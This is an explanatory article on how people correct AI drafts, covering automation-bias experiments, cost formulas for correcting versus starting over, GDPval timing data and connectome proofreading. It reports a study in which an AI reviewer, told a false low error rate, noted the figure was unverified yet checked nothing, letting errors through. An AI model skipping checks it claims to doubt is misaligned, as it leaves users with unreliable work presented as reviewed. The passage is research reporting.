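# How people correct imperfect AI outputs in high-stakes work, and when starting over is faster

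## What correcting a machine's output involves

Correcting a machine's output means taking a draft that a computer has produced, such as a text, an outline on a medical scan, a piece of program code or a proposed match between two fingerprints, and fixing it until a person can take responsibility for it. In a growing number of workplaces, a machine produces the first draft and a reviewer is responsible for checking and correcting it. This saves time only when correcting is faster than doing the work unaided, and it is safe only when the reviewer catches the mistakes that matter.

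A committee secretary might receive automatically generated minutes of an hour-long meeting that give a budget of £40,000 where the treasurer said £14,000, and leave out a decision to postpone the audit. She can change the figure in a few seconds, but finding out that it is wrong takes much longer. The minutes read well and nothing marks the number as doubtful, so she has to compare them with her notes or play back the recording.

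Her correction involves three jobs: noticing that something is wrong, deciding whether to repair the draft or discard it and write the minutes herself, and, if she keeps it, making the repairs. Checking time is the time she spends reading and inspecting, repair time is the time she spends fixing what she finds, and correction time is the sum of the two. Correction time is compared with from-scratch time, which is how long a competent person needs to write the same minutes without the draft. Any mistake still in the minutes when she sends them out is an escaped error.

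Deciding whether to correct the output or start over is awkward because the reviewer has to do it early, with partial knowledge. Two mistakes on the first page suggest more on the second, but she cannot know how many without reading on, and by the time she has read everything, she has already done most of the checking. The choice comes down to comparing the expected time and risk of each option, which people seldom do explicitly.

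### Wrong items and missing items

The secretary has to look for the two mistakes in the minutes in different ways. She can find the wrong figure by comparing each statement in the draft with the recording. But the draft leaves out the postponed audit, so to notice that she has to go through the recording and decide whether each thing people said belongs in the minutes, which is a large part of writing minutes. A reviewer who verifies every sentence of a draft can therefore still miss a serious omission.

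Psychologists who study automation distinguish two errors that a person can make when reviewing a machine's output. Skitka defines both in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on experiments at the University of Illinois at Chicago. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because an automated aid did not detect it. A commission error is following an automated directive or warning without checking it against other available information, or despite contrary information. If the secretary sends out the minutes without the audit decision because the software did not list it, she makes an omission error. If she lets the £40,000 stand, she makes a commission error even though she changed nothing, because she has accepted a wrong suggestion. Both errors stem from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence and weighing it oneself.

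### The cockpit experiments

The terms come from 1990s aviation research by Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, a psychologist then working with NASA's Ames Research Center. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared error rates on a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions.

Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press one button whenever a map showed their aircraft passing a marked point, and another when a gauge went into the red. Half had an automated monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters told this group that the aid could miss events or give faulty information,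 but that the map and gauges were always accurate.

Of the 100 events, the aid gave no message on six and a wrong message on another six. Both groups of students had the same gauges and map. Students without the aid noticed 97% of the unannounced events, missing an average of 0.18 out of six, while students with the aid noticed 59%, missing an average of 2.44. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, and nearly a quarter followed it all six times.

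The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated it. On average they thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so overestimating the aid does not explain these numbers. Feeling less responsible may be a better explanation. In a questionnaire after the task, students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility had made more errors of both kinds, with a correlation of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. Because they answered after the task, some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

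The published paper reports that the unaided group outperformed the group with a very but not perfectly reliable aid. Skitka's report to NASA also gives the total scores, which were higher with the aid (88.67 correct responses out of 100) than without it (83.68). The aided students gained about eleven correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right and lost about six on the twelve where it failed. The aid was therefore worth having if every event matters equally, but not if one of the twelve is an engine fire. On the six unannounced events, any button press counted as noticing, even the wrong button. This helps explain how the unaided group could score 97% there and only about 82% on the ordinary events, where a response had to be correct.

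Undergraduates earning course credit may not behave like pilots, and an aid that fails on twelve events in a hundred would be too unreliable for a real cockpit. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues therefore tested professional pilots in *Automation Bias*. The pilots flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer displays replace most of the dials, and the study put them through simulated flights where they could make both kinds of error. Making pilots formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who reported that they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, though this finding came from an analysis run after the fact. When describing their decisions later, some pilots recalled confirming signs that had never appeared. In another of Mosier's studies, more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

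A second person in the cockpit did not help much either. Skitka tested 144 students, some alone and some in pairs, and found an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six each, with no significant difference between singles and pairs. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to do, to simulate a real co-pilot's other duties. A parallel NASA study with two-person crews of pilots also found that the bias persisted. Adding the word "Verify" to each message made no difference, and a rule to verify every message cannot help with an event that produces no message. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 but left omission errors unchanged.

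### Automation bias, complacency and the opposite fault

Complacency is closely related to automation bias, and writers often use the two terms interchangeably. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey distinguish them in their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. A complacent person monitors an automated process less closely than it needs, typically because other tasks compete for attention, while a person showing automation bias relies on the aid's answer instead of the evidence when making a decision. Parasuraman and Manzey found both in novices and experts, and concluded that the two overlap because attention underlies both. They also judged that neither practice nor instruction eliminates the problem, which fits Skitka's training result, where commission errors fell by a third but remained common.

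The cockpit task shows the overlap. A student who was busy with the joystick, left the gauges to the aid and missed an unannounced event may simply not have looked. Commission errors are harder to interpret. A student who acted on the message may not have looked at the gauge, or may have looked and discounted what it showed. *Automation* sets out both possibilities. A later article on the ethics of the subject, *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, calls the first "weak" automation bias, in which people follow the system's cue, or its silence, without consulting readily accessible contrary evidence. It calls the second "strong" automation bias, in which they know of the contrary evidence and follow the system anyway. The article likens the weak form to complacency and links it to negligence. Parasuraman and Manzey describe a case in between, in which a person looks directly at the contrary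 evidence without taking it in.

One reviewer may skip the checking, while another spends time on it and releases the error anyway. The finished work looks the same, but the difference matters in practice for correction. Alberdi (2009) objects to the label "over-reliance" for a similar reason, because it suggests a single cause. Alberdi argues that omission errors with alerting systems arise through several mechanisms, and that the favoured responses of retraining staff or changing procedures do not address all of them.

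Reviewers also go wrong by rejecting good advice. One possible cause is algorithm aversion, a general preference for human judgement even where an algorithm does as well or better. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies of clinicians using AI, describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written diagnostic cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, a difference well within chance. The model on its own scored 92%, so the doctors who had access to it missed most of the possible benefit. The scores alone don't show whether those doctors saw the right answer and dismissed it or never got it from the model.

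A reviewer who distrusts every output will make no commission errors (accepting a wrong output), but will spend hours redoing correct work and may add mistakes to it. That reviewer would get a perfect score in an experiment that used only wrong outputs. To measure how well people review, researchers need to mix correct and wrong outputs and count both the wrong ones people accept and the correct ones they reject.

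### What studies measure

Researchers use five main measures of correction, and each misses something.

| Measure | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time | Minutes from opening the output to releasing it | How much went on reading, on repairs or on interruptions |
| Active editing time | Time in which the reviewer types, clicks or draws | Reading and thinking |
| Edit distance | The number of changes between the machine's output and the corrected version | The search behind each change, and how serious the mistake was |
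| Perceived effort | The reviewer's own rating of difficulty or strain | Work, and errors, of which the reviewer is unaware |
| Escaped errors | Mistakes still present at release | The cost of catching the others |

The secretary's budget figure shows how far these measures can diverge. Changing £40,000 to £14,000 alters two digits, so the edit distance is tiny and the active editing time is a few seconds, but she may have listened to twenty minutes of recording first. If she had instead rewritten three clumsy paragraphs for style, the edit distance would have been large and the false figure might have stayed in the document. More generally, the first four measures can all improve when a reviewer stops checking the output. Only the count of escaped errors gets worse, and it takes the most work to obtain because someone has to establish the right answer independently.

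People's performance can change even when the effort they report does not. In the first cockpit experiment, students with the aid rated the task as equally difficult and reported the same effort as students without it. They tracked no better with the joystick, but they responded correctly to far more of the ordinary events and missed far more of the unannounced ones.

Another weakness of edit distance is that it depends on what people believe about the draft. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which researchers with relevant expertise edited abstracts of scientific papers for an imaginary conference, with payments that rewarded careful work. Some editors received human-written abstracts and others received AI drafts, and only part of each group was told the source. Editors who did not know the source changed the human-written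 abstracts more than the AI drafts, and tended to find the AI drafts more readable. Editors who knew the source made fewer changes to the human-written abstracts, which brought the amount of editing in the two groups closer together. Disclosure did not change the abstracts, so edit distance partly reflected the editors' opinion of the writer.

A second group of experts then acted as referees and voted to accept or reject the edited abstracts without knowing who had written or edited them. The origin of the text made no difference to their votes. The number of edits did correlate with acceptance, but it is only a loose guide in any single case. Hazra and colleagues print two edited versions of one AI draft, with edit distances of 99 and 120, and the referees rejected one and accepted the other. The votes also measure quality rather than the number of errors the editors missed.

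### Automation bias with current AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence, concludes that automation bias persists in some contexts with new AI tools, which are far less simple than the rule-following cockpit aids of the 1990s. It finds evidence of the bias in highly automated tasks and in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. The size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and the reviewer's accountability. The report gives much the same two reasons for the bias as the older literature, that people overlook signs of an error or think the system's judgement is better than their own. It also cites a study in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted towards the opinions it suggested, both in the text and in their own minds. This is a problem for anyone who relies on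 review, because in such cases the draft changes the standard by which the reviewer judges it.

Bengio and colleagues' main example is an experiment with 2,784 participants, which *Bias in the Loop* reports in full. The participants saw tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports alongside values that an AI system had extracted from them, and had to accept each value or flag it as wrong. As Bengio and colleagues summarise the result, people were less likely to correct a wrong value when correcting it took extra effort, and also when they held more favourable attitudes to AI. The finding about attitudes is a correlation, based on a survey that a subset of the participants had completed a week earlier. The finding about effort means that a laborious repair can discourage a reviewer from reporting an error at all. An employer who makes "accept" a single click but requires typing for every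 correction should expect fewer corrections, however accurate the machine is.

Sánchez is less certain about the harm. In the randomised trials he reviews, AI support improved detection in bounded tasks such as finding growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The evidence that reliance on AI impairs doctors comes from single studies or weaker designs, and he thinks it does not establish how large or lasting the effect is. The two assessments are compatible, because reviewers can be biased towards a machine's answers and still do better with it overall, as the students in the cockpit simulation did.

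Over time, working with AI may also weaken the skill people need to notice its mistakes. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by about 6% after some months of working with it. Sánchez's colonoscopy figures make the drop look larger. Unassisted doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before AI became routine and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of six percentage points, or about a fifth. The study compared two periods with no randomised control group, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could account for part of the fall.

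## When correcting costs more than starting over

A short formula can show whether correcting an AI's output is better than starting over, if it includes the later harm from missed errors. With plausible numbers, starting over can be the better choice even when correcting takes less than half as long.

### Clock time and full cost

Suppose the committee secretary now gets a machine draft after every short meeting. The figures in this table are invented, and each is an average over many meetings.

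| Symbol | Meaning | Hypothetical value |
|---|---|---|
| H | From-scratch time | 30 minutes |
| V | Checking time for each draft | 10 minutes |
| q | Share of drafts that contain an error | 30% |
| s | Share of those errors that she finds | 80% |
| R | Repair time for an error she finds | 15 minutes |
| c | Later cost of an escaped error | 600 minutes |
| u | Share of minutes with an error when she writes them unaided | 1% |

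She checks every draft, so she always spends V. She spends R only when a draft contains an error and she finds it, which happens in a share q × s of cases. Her average time on the clock is therefore:

V + qsR = 10 + (0.3 × 0.8 × 15) = 13.6 minutes

Writing the minutes herself takes 30, so the draft seems to save her 16.4 minutes a meeting. But she misses a fifth of the errors, and 6% of the minutes she sends out are wrong. Each of those costs ten hours of somebody's time later, perhaps to reverse a payment made on a false budget figure. The full cost adds this in:

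V + qsR + q(1 − s)c = 13.6 + (0.3 × 0.2 × 600) = 49.6 minutes

Her unaided work has a full cost too, because she makes mistakes of her own:

H + uc = 30 + (0.01 × 600) = 36 minutes

Correcting the draft takes nearly 14 minutes longer per meeting than starting over. The extra time won't appear on her timesheet because it falls on whoever has to sort out the payment.

The formula is a simplification that allows at most one error per draft and gives every error the same weight. It leaves out the time she spends instructing the machine and waiting for it, and any time she wastes changing something that was already right.

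### The break-even cost of an escaped error

The later cost of an error is usually the hardest of these numbers to estimate, so it helps to ask how large it would have to be to change the decision. The draft saves the secretary 16.4 minutes a meeting and adds five errors per hundred meetings, the difference between 6% and 1%. The two options cost the same when 0.05 × c equals 16.4, which makes c 328 minutes. In general:

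break-even c = (H − V − qsR) ÷ (q(1 − s) − u)

She should correct the draft if a typical error she misses would take less than about five and a half hours to fix, and write the minutes herself if it would take longer.

The break-even figure depends heavily on the share of errors she finds. If she caught 90% instead of 80% in the same ten minutes, it would rise from 328 minutes to about 800. Few offices know this share, because they have no record of the errors nobody noticed.

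In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) proposes that anyone who claims that AI saves time should report the break-even cost of an error whenever the tool is faster but makes more errors. The paper is an unreviewed preprint by an independent researcher, but health economists have long used the same calculation, dividing a treatment's extra cost by the extra health it brings. Researchers can publish the break-even cost without deciding how bad an error is, and readers can compare it with the stakes in their own work.

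Lijo calculates the break-even point for an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with consultants. The experimenters had chosen a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and got the answer right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes each but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred, so using GPT-4 saved time overall only if undoing a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes. A second group, who had GPT-4 without the introduction, were slower but more accurate than the first, and their break-even point was 49 minutes. Either trade would be worthwhile only if a wrong answer to a client could be undone unusually quickly.

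A tool can also make people slower but more accurate. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with access to GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case and scored 6.5% higher on their reasoning. In such cases the rule is reversed, and the tool is worth using only if the harm from mistakes exceeds the break-even figure.

### When repair means redoing the work

Some faults can't be fixed by editing the draft. If the software has mixed up two speakers throughout the meeting, the secretary may have to discard the draft and write the minutes from the recording. Repair then takes as long as writing from scratch, so her clock time is V + qsH. With her numbers, this is 17.2 minutes, the full cost rises to 53.2 minutes, and the break-even cost of an error falls to 256 minutes. These figures ignore the occasional mistake in what she rewrites.

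In this case, correction saves time only if checking time, as a fraction of from-scratch time, is smaller than the share of drafts she keeps. She keeps 76%, and starting from scratch takes 30 minutes, so she would lose time only if checking took more than about 23 minutes. If four in five drafts were unusable and she caught every one, ten minutes of checking per draft would bring her average to 34 minutes, longer than starting from scratch.

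Writers on AI at work have arrived at similar rules. *The Futzing Fraction* (2025), a blog post, compares the time a person would take unaided with the time needed to run the machine and check its output, given the probability that the output is correct. *Management as AI superpower*, an essay on delegating to AI, says, for example, that a one-hour task whose result takes thirty minutes to check is worth handing over only if the chance of success is very high. If the machine's running time is negligible, any chance above 50% saves some time on average, but at 60% the saving is only six minutes.

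### What OpenAI's figures show

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, provides times for this redo-everything version of the formula. It covers 1,320 office tasks from 44 occupations, which experienced professionals built from their own work. On 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared unlabelled outputs from AI models with a human expert's version. The experts needed 404 minutes on average, by their own estimates, which colleagues checked. A grader seeing a task for the first time needed 109 minutes to assess the outputs, which the paper uses as the checking time.

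GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, took about 4.5 minutes per task, and graders preferred its output to the expert's 39% of the time. The calculation assumes that an expert reviews every output, keeps it if it is better than the expert's own work would have been, and otherwise does the whole task again:

4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) ≈ 360 minutes

This is 1.12 times as fast as working unaided and saves about 44 minutes on a job of nearly seven hours. If the expert instead keeps asking for new outputs until one is good enough, the average falls to about 291 minutes, or 1.39 times as fast as working unaided.

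| Model | Preferred to the expert's work | Speed counting only the model's running time | Speed with one try, then a full redo | Speed with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

An expert would have finished sooner without GPT-4o, the oldest of the four models, and persisting with it would have taken more than twice as long as working alone. Review took a little over a quarter of the time an expert needed to do the task, so a model had to win more than about 27% of comparisons to save time, and o4-mini barely did. Axios gave a very different impression in *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), which reported that leading models could complete the tasks roughly a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts,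 but added that this counted only the models' running time and fees.

The 1.12 figure is too pessimistic in one respect, because it includes a full redo of every output that fails to beat the expert's, even if the output is usable. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to judge GPT-5's losing outputs, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If experts redid only that share of the failures, trying GPT-5 once would be roughly 2.2 times as fast as working unaided. Lijo makes no assumption about how much repair a failed output needs and concludes that the speed-up for GPT-5 lies between 1.12 and 3.56. The upper figure applies if no output needs repair, since checking would still take 109 minutes.

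In other respects the calculation favors the model. It assumes that reviewers catch every unsatisfactory output. About 3% of GPT-5's failures were catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their figures leave out the cost of such mistakes. The repeated-tries column also applies the same average chance of success to each attempt, although a model that fails a task once is more likely than average to fail it again. The calculation may also understate the benefit of using the model, because experts may learn to give better instructions between attempts and because it leaves out the review that a human's work would normally get.

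The checking time is uncertain because graders were choosing the better of two or more pieces of work, which is a different task from making one safe to release. In a later version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues keep the same speed figures and add a breakdown of faults. GPT-5 had factual errors in 2.2% of all samples and left out required content in 5.4%. A reviewer can find missing content only by checking the output against the request and its files, so a quick read of the output alone would miss the more common of these two faults.

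Newer models score much higher. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that GPT-5.2 beat or tied the experts in 70.9% of comparisons, and *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5. These scores include ties, which the 2025 formula counted as failures. If ties are good enough to keep and review still takes 109 minutes, an expert using a model that scores 84.9% would be about 2.3 times as fast as one working unaided. Review would then take nearly two thirds of the total time. If experts still spent 109 minutes reviewing each output, even an instant, flawless model could make them at most 3.7 times as fast.

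A more recent estimate, by the management scholar Ethan Mollick, is more optimistic. He calculated that GPT-5.4 saves 4 hours 38 minutes on a seven-hour task after retries and review, according to Blockchain News' *GPT-5.4 GDPval Results*. This is his own extrapolation, reported second-hand, and it assumes one hour for review, whereas the original paper measured almost two.

Another comparison suggests a smaller gain when experts stay involved. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value AI produces per unit of energy, estimates that experts working with AI took 23% less time than experts alone on tasks of a little under an hour, with an uncertainty range from 5% more time to 46% less. Most of the time savings from AI systems in that study came from removing the expert altogether.

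### How long to keep checking

GDPval's formula treats checking time as fixed, but a reviewer can decide to look for longer. Lijo models this decision as a search, using mathematics that B. O. Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. If an error is present, the reviewer has the same chance of finding it in each minute of looking, provided she hasn't found it already. The share of errors found after V minutes is then:

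s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and κ (kappa) is the average time a reviewer takes to find an error. If κ is five minutes, the reviewer finds 63% of errors within five minutes, 86% within ten and 95% within fifteen. The reviewer finds fewer errors in each successive five minutes.

Another minute of checking is worthwhile if it saves more than a minute on average. Finding an error saves c − R, the later cost minus the repair. The chance of finding one in the next minute is roughly the chance that an undetected error remains, divided by κ. Checking therefore pays as long as the chance of a remaining error is above a threshold:

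threshold = κ ÷ (c − R)

If κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, the threshold is 0.85%. A reviewer who wants to minimise the total time lost shouldn't check at all if the machine's error rate is below this. If the rate is higher, she should check until the chance of a remaining error has fallen to 0.85%.

In the model, the threshold doesn't depend on the machine's error rate, so a reviewer who knows that rate stops at the same level of remaining risk whether the machine is poor or fairly good. With a better machine she reaches that level sooner, but she leaves just as many errors in the finished work. The table applies the formulas to these values, first for a reviewer who knows the true error rate and then for one who believes it is a tenth of that.

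| Share of drafts with an error | Checking time, true rate known | Errors that escape | Checking time, rate believed ten times lower | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 0.85% | 6.3 min | 8.5% |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 0.8 min | 8.5% |
| 3% | 6.3 min | 0.85% | 0 | 3% |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 0.85% | 0 | 1% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% |

Cutting the machine's error rate from 30% to 3% saves the well-informed reviewer 11.5 minutes a draft but doesn't change how many errors escape. Quality improves only when the machine becomes reliable enough not to need checking. Until then, making errors quicker to find can reduce the number that escape, because it lowers κ and therefore the threshold. Researchers have tried several ways of making outputs easier to verify, with mixed results.

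By the same formulas, the draft is worth having for the secretary after all. Finding 80% of errors in ten minutes implies a κ of about 6.2 minutes and a threshold of about 1.1%, and with these values she should check each draft for nearly 21 minutes. Her clock time would rise from 13.6 minutes to 25, but her full cost would fall from 49.6 minutes to 31.5, below the 36 minutes for writing unaided. The draft would save her five minutes on the clock instead of sixteen.

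### Why over-trust looks fast

The right-hand columns of the table describe a reviewer who trusts the AI too much. At a true error rate of 30%, she finishes each draft about 12 minutes sooner than her well-informed colleague, so a manager who looked only at review time would think she was the better reviewer. But she misses ten times as many errors, and once the time lost later to those errors is included, she has lost 33.5 minutes per draft.

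Overestimating the machine's error rate wastes much less time than underestimating it. A reviewer who thinks the rate is ten times higher than it is checks for longer than she needs to, but she also catches more errors, so she loses only about seven minutes a draft overall. Someone unsure of the error rate should therefore lean towards checking too much.

Measuring the true error rate also takes work. To be 95% confident that a machine's error rate is below 0.85%, a reviewer would have to check 352 of its drafts thoroughly and find no errors. The result would hold only for that kind of task.

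The consultants in Dell'Acqua and colleagues' experiment were faster and more often wrong, which is what over-trust would produce. Lijo points out that people who trusted GPT-4 as much as it deserved might have behaved the same way if they thought little was at stake, and the published data can't separate the two explanations.

### Where the model fails

Lijo's exact results depend on assuming that a draft contains at most one error that matters, that the chance of finding it follows the formula above, and that a repaired draft is sound. They also depend on the reviewer aiming to minimise total cost, including costs to other people, and deciding in advance how long to check.

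The level of escaped errors does not stay constant if the search follows a different curve, or if the reviewer stops as soon as she finds one error. In the second case, 0.84% of drafts go out wrong when the machine's error rate is 2%, and 0.60% when it is 30%, so slightly more bad drafts go out with the better machine. The finding about over-trust holds whatever curve the search follows. A reviewer who expects fewer errors spends no more time checking than before and catches no more errors.

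The search formula also implies that a patient reviewer will eventually find everything. This is doubtful for omissions such as the postponed audit, which the secretary cannot find by rereading the draft. The value of κ may change as the machine improves, because people searching images tend to miss things that rarely appear. If errors become harder to spot as they become rarer, a better machine saves less than the formula predicts.

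The assumption about motives is the weakest. Reviewers often face no consequences for the errors they miss, and may never hear about them. People can also rely on a machine without overestimating it. The students in the cockpit experiment underestimated their aid but still relied on it.

### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested part of the model in an experiment, but the reviewers were AI systems, so the results are not direct evidence about people. Claude Sonnet 5.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, checked one-page briefs containing nine figures from company accounts. Each brief was either correct or contained one planted error. Claude could look up the true figures one line at a time, and its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Checking all nine lines therefore counted as 27 minutes, which is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of the briefs are wrong.

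When the instructions gave the true error rate, the model checked more as the rate rose, but the increase was not gradual, which is what the theory predicts. In 96% of these reviews, it looked up either none of the nine lines or all of them. At a 2% error rate it usually looked up none, and at 10% or more it always looked up all nine. A full check caught every planted error, so the experiment could not show whether missed errors settle at a constant level.

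Lijo then gave the model briefs, 30% of which were wrong, and told it in some reviews that the rate was 3%. The model let no errors through when given the true rate. When told 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. Based on the times in its instructions, the model saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes later. Adding an instruction to treat the claimed rate as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model wrote that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

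Errors escaped only when the model never looked up a line that would have exposed them. People are less dependable when they do look, since Parasuraman and Manzey describe operators who look directly at contrary evidence without taking it in. Lijo's study is also small, with one reviewing model and one kind of task, and the paper discloses that Claude helped prepare it.

In a final comparison, correction cost more than starting over. A cheaper model, Claude Haiku 5.5, drafted 20 briefs for Sonnet to review, and Sonnet also wrote the same 20 briefs from scratch. The final briefs had no errors with either method. Haiku's drafts contained no mistakes, but Sonnet had no information about their quality and checked every line. Drafting and reviewing together cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs itself, and took 3.2 times as long.

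## Proofreading automated maps of neurons

Neuroscientists who map brains correct machine output on a very large scale, and several projects have published how long the work takes. Software traces the cells in microscope images of brain tissue, and people called proofreaders find and fix its mistakes. The finished map, or connectome, records the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses through which they pass signals. A wrong map doesn't injure anyone, but other researchers rely on it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* that an error in tracing a neuron affects every circuit that neuron belongs to.

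### From images to a wiring diagram

An electron microscope can show details a few millionths of a millimetre across, fine enough to reveal a neuron's thinnest branches and its synapses. Berg, Beckett and colleagues ran seven of these microscopes for 13 months to image the brain and nerve cord of one male fruit fly (*Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, 2025). The resulting three-dimensional image has 160 trillion voxels, or 3D pixels.

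Software then divides the image into segments, each of which should be one cell or part of one. In the male fly it produced about 90 million segments for fewer than 170,000 neurons, so most were small fragments. Other software detects the synapses. Once proofreaders have corrected the segments, combining them with the synapses shows which neuron connects to which.

The segmentation software makes mistakes where a slice of tissue is missing, damaged or unevenly stained (Brown, Kirjner and colleagues, 2025, *ConnectomeBench*), and sometimes where the image is good. The two main kinds of mistake are false splits and false merges. A false split breaks one cell into pieces, and proofreaders repair it by joining the segments. A false merge joins two different cells into one, and proofreaders repair it by cutting the segment apart. Papers in the field often call a correct join a "merge" too, so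 the word can refer to either an error or a repair.

### Why false merges cost more to fix

Joining two segments takes little effort once the proofreader knows which two belong together. To undo a false merge, the proofreader has to search what looks like one large, tangled cell for the place where two cells were joined, which could be anywhere along their branches. The proofreader then has to mark which side belongs to which cell and check that the cut doesn't remove part of the wrong one. A single segment can contain as many as 20 false merges.

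A false split leaves real connections out of the map, because the synapses on the loose fragment aren't linked to any known neuron. A false merge assigns one neuron's connections to another, and these false connections look real to anyone using the map.

Segmentation software usually starts by dividing the image into too many small pieces, then joins neighbouring pieces that seem to belong together. Engineers can reduce false merges by requiring stronger evidence for each join, but this produces more false splits. Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) write in *Autoproof* that teams often choose this cautious setting because false merges generally take more labour to correct. If correcting a false merge takes ten times as long as correcting a false split, for example, avoiding one false merge is worth up to ten extra false splits.

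Letting software join pieces more freely can be the better choice if a team can cut false merges apart quickly. *NeuVue* (Xenes, Kitchell and colleagues, 2022) contrasts two earlier projects. The team that mapped part of a fly brain, the "hemibrain", let its software join pieces freely because proofreaders could correct the false merges efficiently. The team that mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain tissue was more cautious and ended up with more broken axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. A cautious setting saves labour partly because proofreaders leave most of the extra splits unrepaired.

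### The three workflows

Fly brain projects usually correct errors in three stages, which Huang and colleagues call cleaving, focused proofreading and orphan linking.

Cleaving comes first and corrects false merges. Xenes and colleagues describe similar work in NeuVue, their web-based proofreading system, on a cubic millimetre of mouse brain known as the MICrONS dataset. A neuron has only one nucleus, so a segment with two or more almost certainly contains a false merge, and the team found about 6,000 such segments. The proofreader opens one and asks the software to draw a dotted path from one cell body to another. The proofreader follows the path through the images to find where the two cells were wrongly joined, puts red points on one side of the error and blue points on the other, and previews the cut that the software calculates from them. If another route still connects the two cell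 bodies, the proofreader repeats the process.

Experts took an average of 25.6 minutes per segment, according to the paper, but its total of 1,441 hours for the same 1,628 segments is 53 minutes each. The lower average may leave out some very long sessions. Less experienced proofreaders, who worked only on segments with two nuclei, took 15.6 minutes per segment by the paper's average and 21 minutes by its totals. Some of the hardest errors to see were places where slightly misaligned images had joined two branches end to end, so they looked like one.

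Focused proofreading deals with likely false splits. The proofreader sees two segments and the spot where they may meet, and decides whether to join them. The segmentation software scored these pairs just too low to join them automatically. In the male fly, proofreaders joined about one pair in five. Huang and colleagues don't give a time per decision, but NeuVue's proofreaders took about a minute and a half to decide whether to approve a proposed cut, which is a comparable judgement. Novices were about as fast as experts.

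In orphan linking, proofreaders join leftover fragments to the rest of their cells. The proofreader gets a fragment with no suggestion of where it belongs and has to search around it for the place where the cell continues. This search takes nearly all the time, since the repair is a single join. Huang and colleagues estimate that a proofreader completes about 200 of these tasks a day, or one every 2.4 minutes in an eight-hour day. Proofreaders have far too many fragments to get through them all, and they start with those that have the most synapses because these add the most to the map.

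### When suggested cuts didn't save time

NeuVue compares checking a machine's proposed repairs with finding errors without them. For some of the mouse segments, an algorithm suggested where to cut and placed the red and blue points. Proofreaders could confirm the cut, send it for refinement, reject it, reject it but report a false merge nearby, or say they were unsure. The software made the confirmed cuts, and experts handled the rest by hand. The experts took an average of 6.8 minutes to move badly placed points and 6.5 minutes to search for an error that the algorithm had missed or that was hard to judge.

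Proofreaders sent about 4,500 of the roughly 7,500 suggestions for this extra work, so they could use fewer than half as they stood. Using the suggestions, proofreaders separated 2,468 neurons in a total of 1,587 hours, or about 39 minutes per neuron. Proofreaders who found the errors themselves along the dotted path separated 12,152 neurons in 2,009 hours, or about 10 minutes per neuron.

Proofreading a neuron therefore seems to take four times as long with the suggestions, but much of the difference comes from how the team used them. The managers were cautious with novices and had five or six judge each location, which took 827 hours. With one novice per location, each neuron would have taken about 21 minutes, still twice as long as without the suggestions. Xenes and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to better software and a simpler workflow that let proofreaders find and cut an error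 in one task. The proofreaders had also had practice by then, having seen hundreds of errors while judging the suggestions.

The comparison therefore doesn't show that the suggestions themselves slowed anyone down, but it does show how they could. Reviewers who reject most suggestions spend time judging them and still have to do nearly all of the original job.

### What a whole brain costs

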